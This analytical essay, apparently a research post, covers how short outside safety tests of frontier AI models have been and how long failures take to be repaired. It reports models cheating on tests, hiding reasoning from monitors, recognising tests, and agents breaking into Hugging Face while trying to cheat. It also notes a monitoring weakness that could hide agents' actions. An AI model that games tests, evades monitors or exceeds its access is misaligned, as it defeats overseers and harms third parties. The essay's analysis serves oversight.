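miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and the compiler only spot-checked it, so the figures need some caution.

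| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

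None of these periods reaches the 20 business days that the EU's July 2025 code of practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. By comparison, OpenAI's outside testers had about two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its May 2024 launch, although individual testers may have had less.

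Outside tests in the reasoning era have been short, but the list isn't enough to show that they keep getting shorter, because the times don't fall steadily and the evaluators were looking for different things.

Short tests are especially likely to miss rare failures. At o3's cheating rate of 0.7%, a tester needs about 427 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 30,000. A tester can run a quick chatbot test that many times, but may not be able to do so with tasks that each take an agent several hours.

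Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Rogero describes a March 2026 report in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and searched for the answers. It succeeded in two attempts and failed in 16 others.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, less than a third of the rate in real tasks. If the next version recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to 1% even though the model still cheats in 10% of real tasks.

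These figures are invented. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test at length and still cheat openly, so a model that knows about a test doesn't always hide its cheating. METR found the openness somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had noticed the bad behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. So far, the main evidence that a problem has been fixed has been a lower rate of it on a new test. For these models, someone would also need to look inside the developer's systems to confirm the fix.

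Less readable reasoning would make that harder. METR noted in June 2025 that o3's reasoning was terse and often not in complete sentences, though people and classifiers could still follow it. Later that summer, METR (2025) reported that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect the clue's use from the text. So far, readable reasoning has probably shortened the lag more than its decline has lengthened it. This could change if developers train models to satisfy the monitors, because research that Rogero cites found that such training can lead models to hide their reasoning while they continue to cheat.

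### How far the baseline can predict

If failures of reasoning models follow the earlier pattern, at least half will still lack a lasting repair in July 2028, 46 months after the start date. Using the best-fitting start dates raises the minimum to 56 months, which moves this to May 2029. Even the looser definition of repair, with calibration counted as repaired, gives a median between June 2027 and March 2028. A lasting repair for cheating by December 2026 would therefore be unusual, and the fact that models still cheat doesn't show that developers have become slower.

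The baseline also gives reason to question optimistic claims. If a developer promises to end cheating within a year, it is promising something that did not happen in any of the nine earlier cases under the strict definition. It may still be possible, but the developer should be able to explain what has changed.

We can't predict from the earlier lags which failure will appear next or how much damage it will do. They are too few and too heavily selected, and the two newer cases are among the most famous of their period. The baseline also treats each failure as separate, so we can't use it to predict when one will contribute to another. OpenAI names cheating as a main driver of the Hugging Face break-in, so in that case an unrepaired failure contributed to a more serious one.

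Calendar age may also be misleading, because models can change far more in the 27 months after one shift than in the 27 months after another. In June 2025, METR judged the cheating it had seen relatively benign, and thought that situations in which it caused serious harm were rather contrived. Thirteen months later, agents trying to cheat on a test broke into another company.

### Is an equal lag good enough?

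Matching the lag in earlier cases is a reasonable minimum standard when a failure mainly inconveniences the user and can be undone. If a model pads its answers or refuses a harmless request, the user can usually notice the problem and try another product. It would be hard to argue that developers must fix needless refusals faster in 2028 than they did in 2024.

The same delay does more harm when the failure is more serious. If a failure does a steady amount of harm each day until a stopgap arrives, the total harm is the daily amount multiplied by the lag. A failure that does ten times as much harm per day would therefore do as much in four days as the lesser one does in 40.

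The Hugging Face break-in left less time to respond. The agents compromised the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI began containment on 20 July. If OpenAI had taken 90 days instead of nine, the agents might have attacked more companies, but the harm from those first three days would have been the same. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to refuse the risk. To prevent this kind of harm, a stopgap has to be in place before the agent runs, which means a lag of zero or less by the measure used for the earlier cases.

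There are good objections. Earlier failures, such as Copilot's replies about suicide, could also be serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the protections that customers' agents have, so the case may be weak evidence about products. Strict precautions are also burdensome. OpenAI says its pause delayed frontier research and required a great deal of engineering.

The first objection supports being stricter about some chatbot failures, but not being lenient with agents. The second is stronger, but it depends on scale. OpenAI published the hundredfold reduction without the underlying rates, which only it can provide. If the unprotected rate were one attack in 100 runs, the protected rate would be one in 10,000, and a service with a million such runs a day would still have 100 attacks daily. The real numbers could be far lower.

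The drawbacks of precautions have to be weighed against the chance of something worse. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. Nobody can know whether it is, but a policy of learning from each failure works only if people can still correct every failure after it happens. The earlier cases can't guarantee that, because none of them tested it.

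OpenAI has in effect accepted a stricter standard for some of its work. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, an alert led staff to the message board two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test continue.

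Outsiders have not yet confirmed that the new system works. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which had helped investigate the break-in, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
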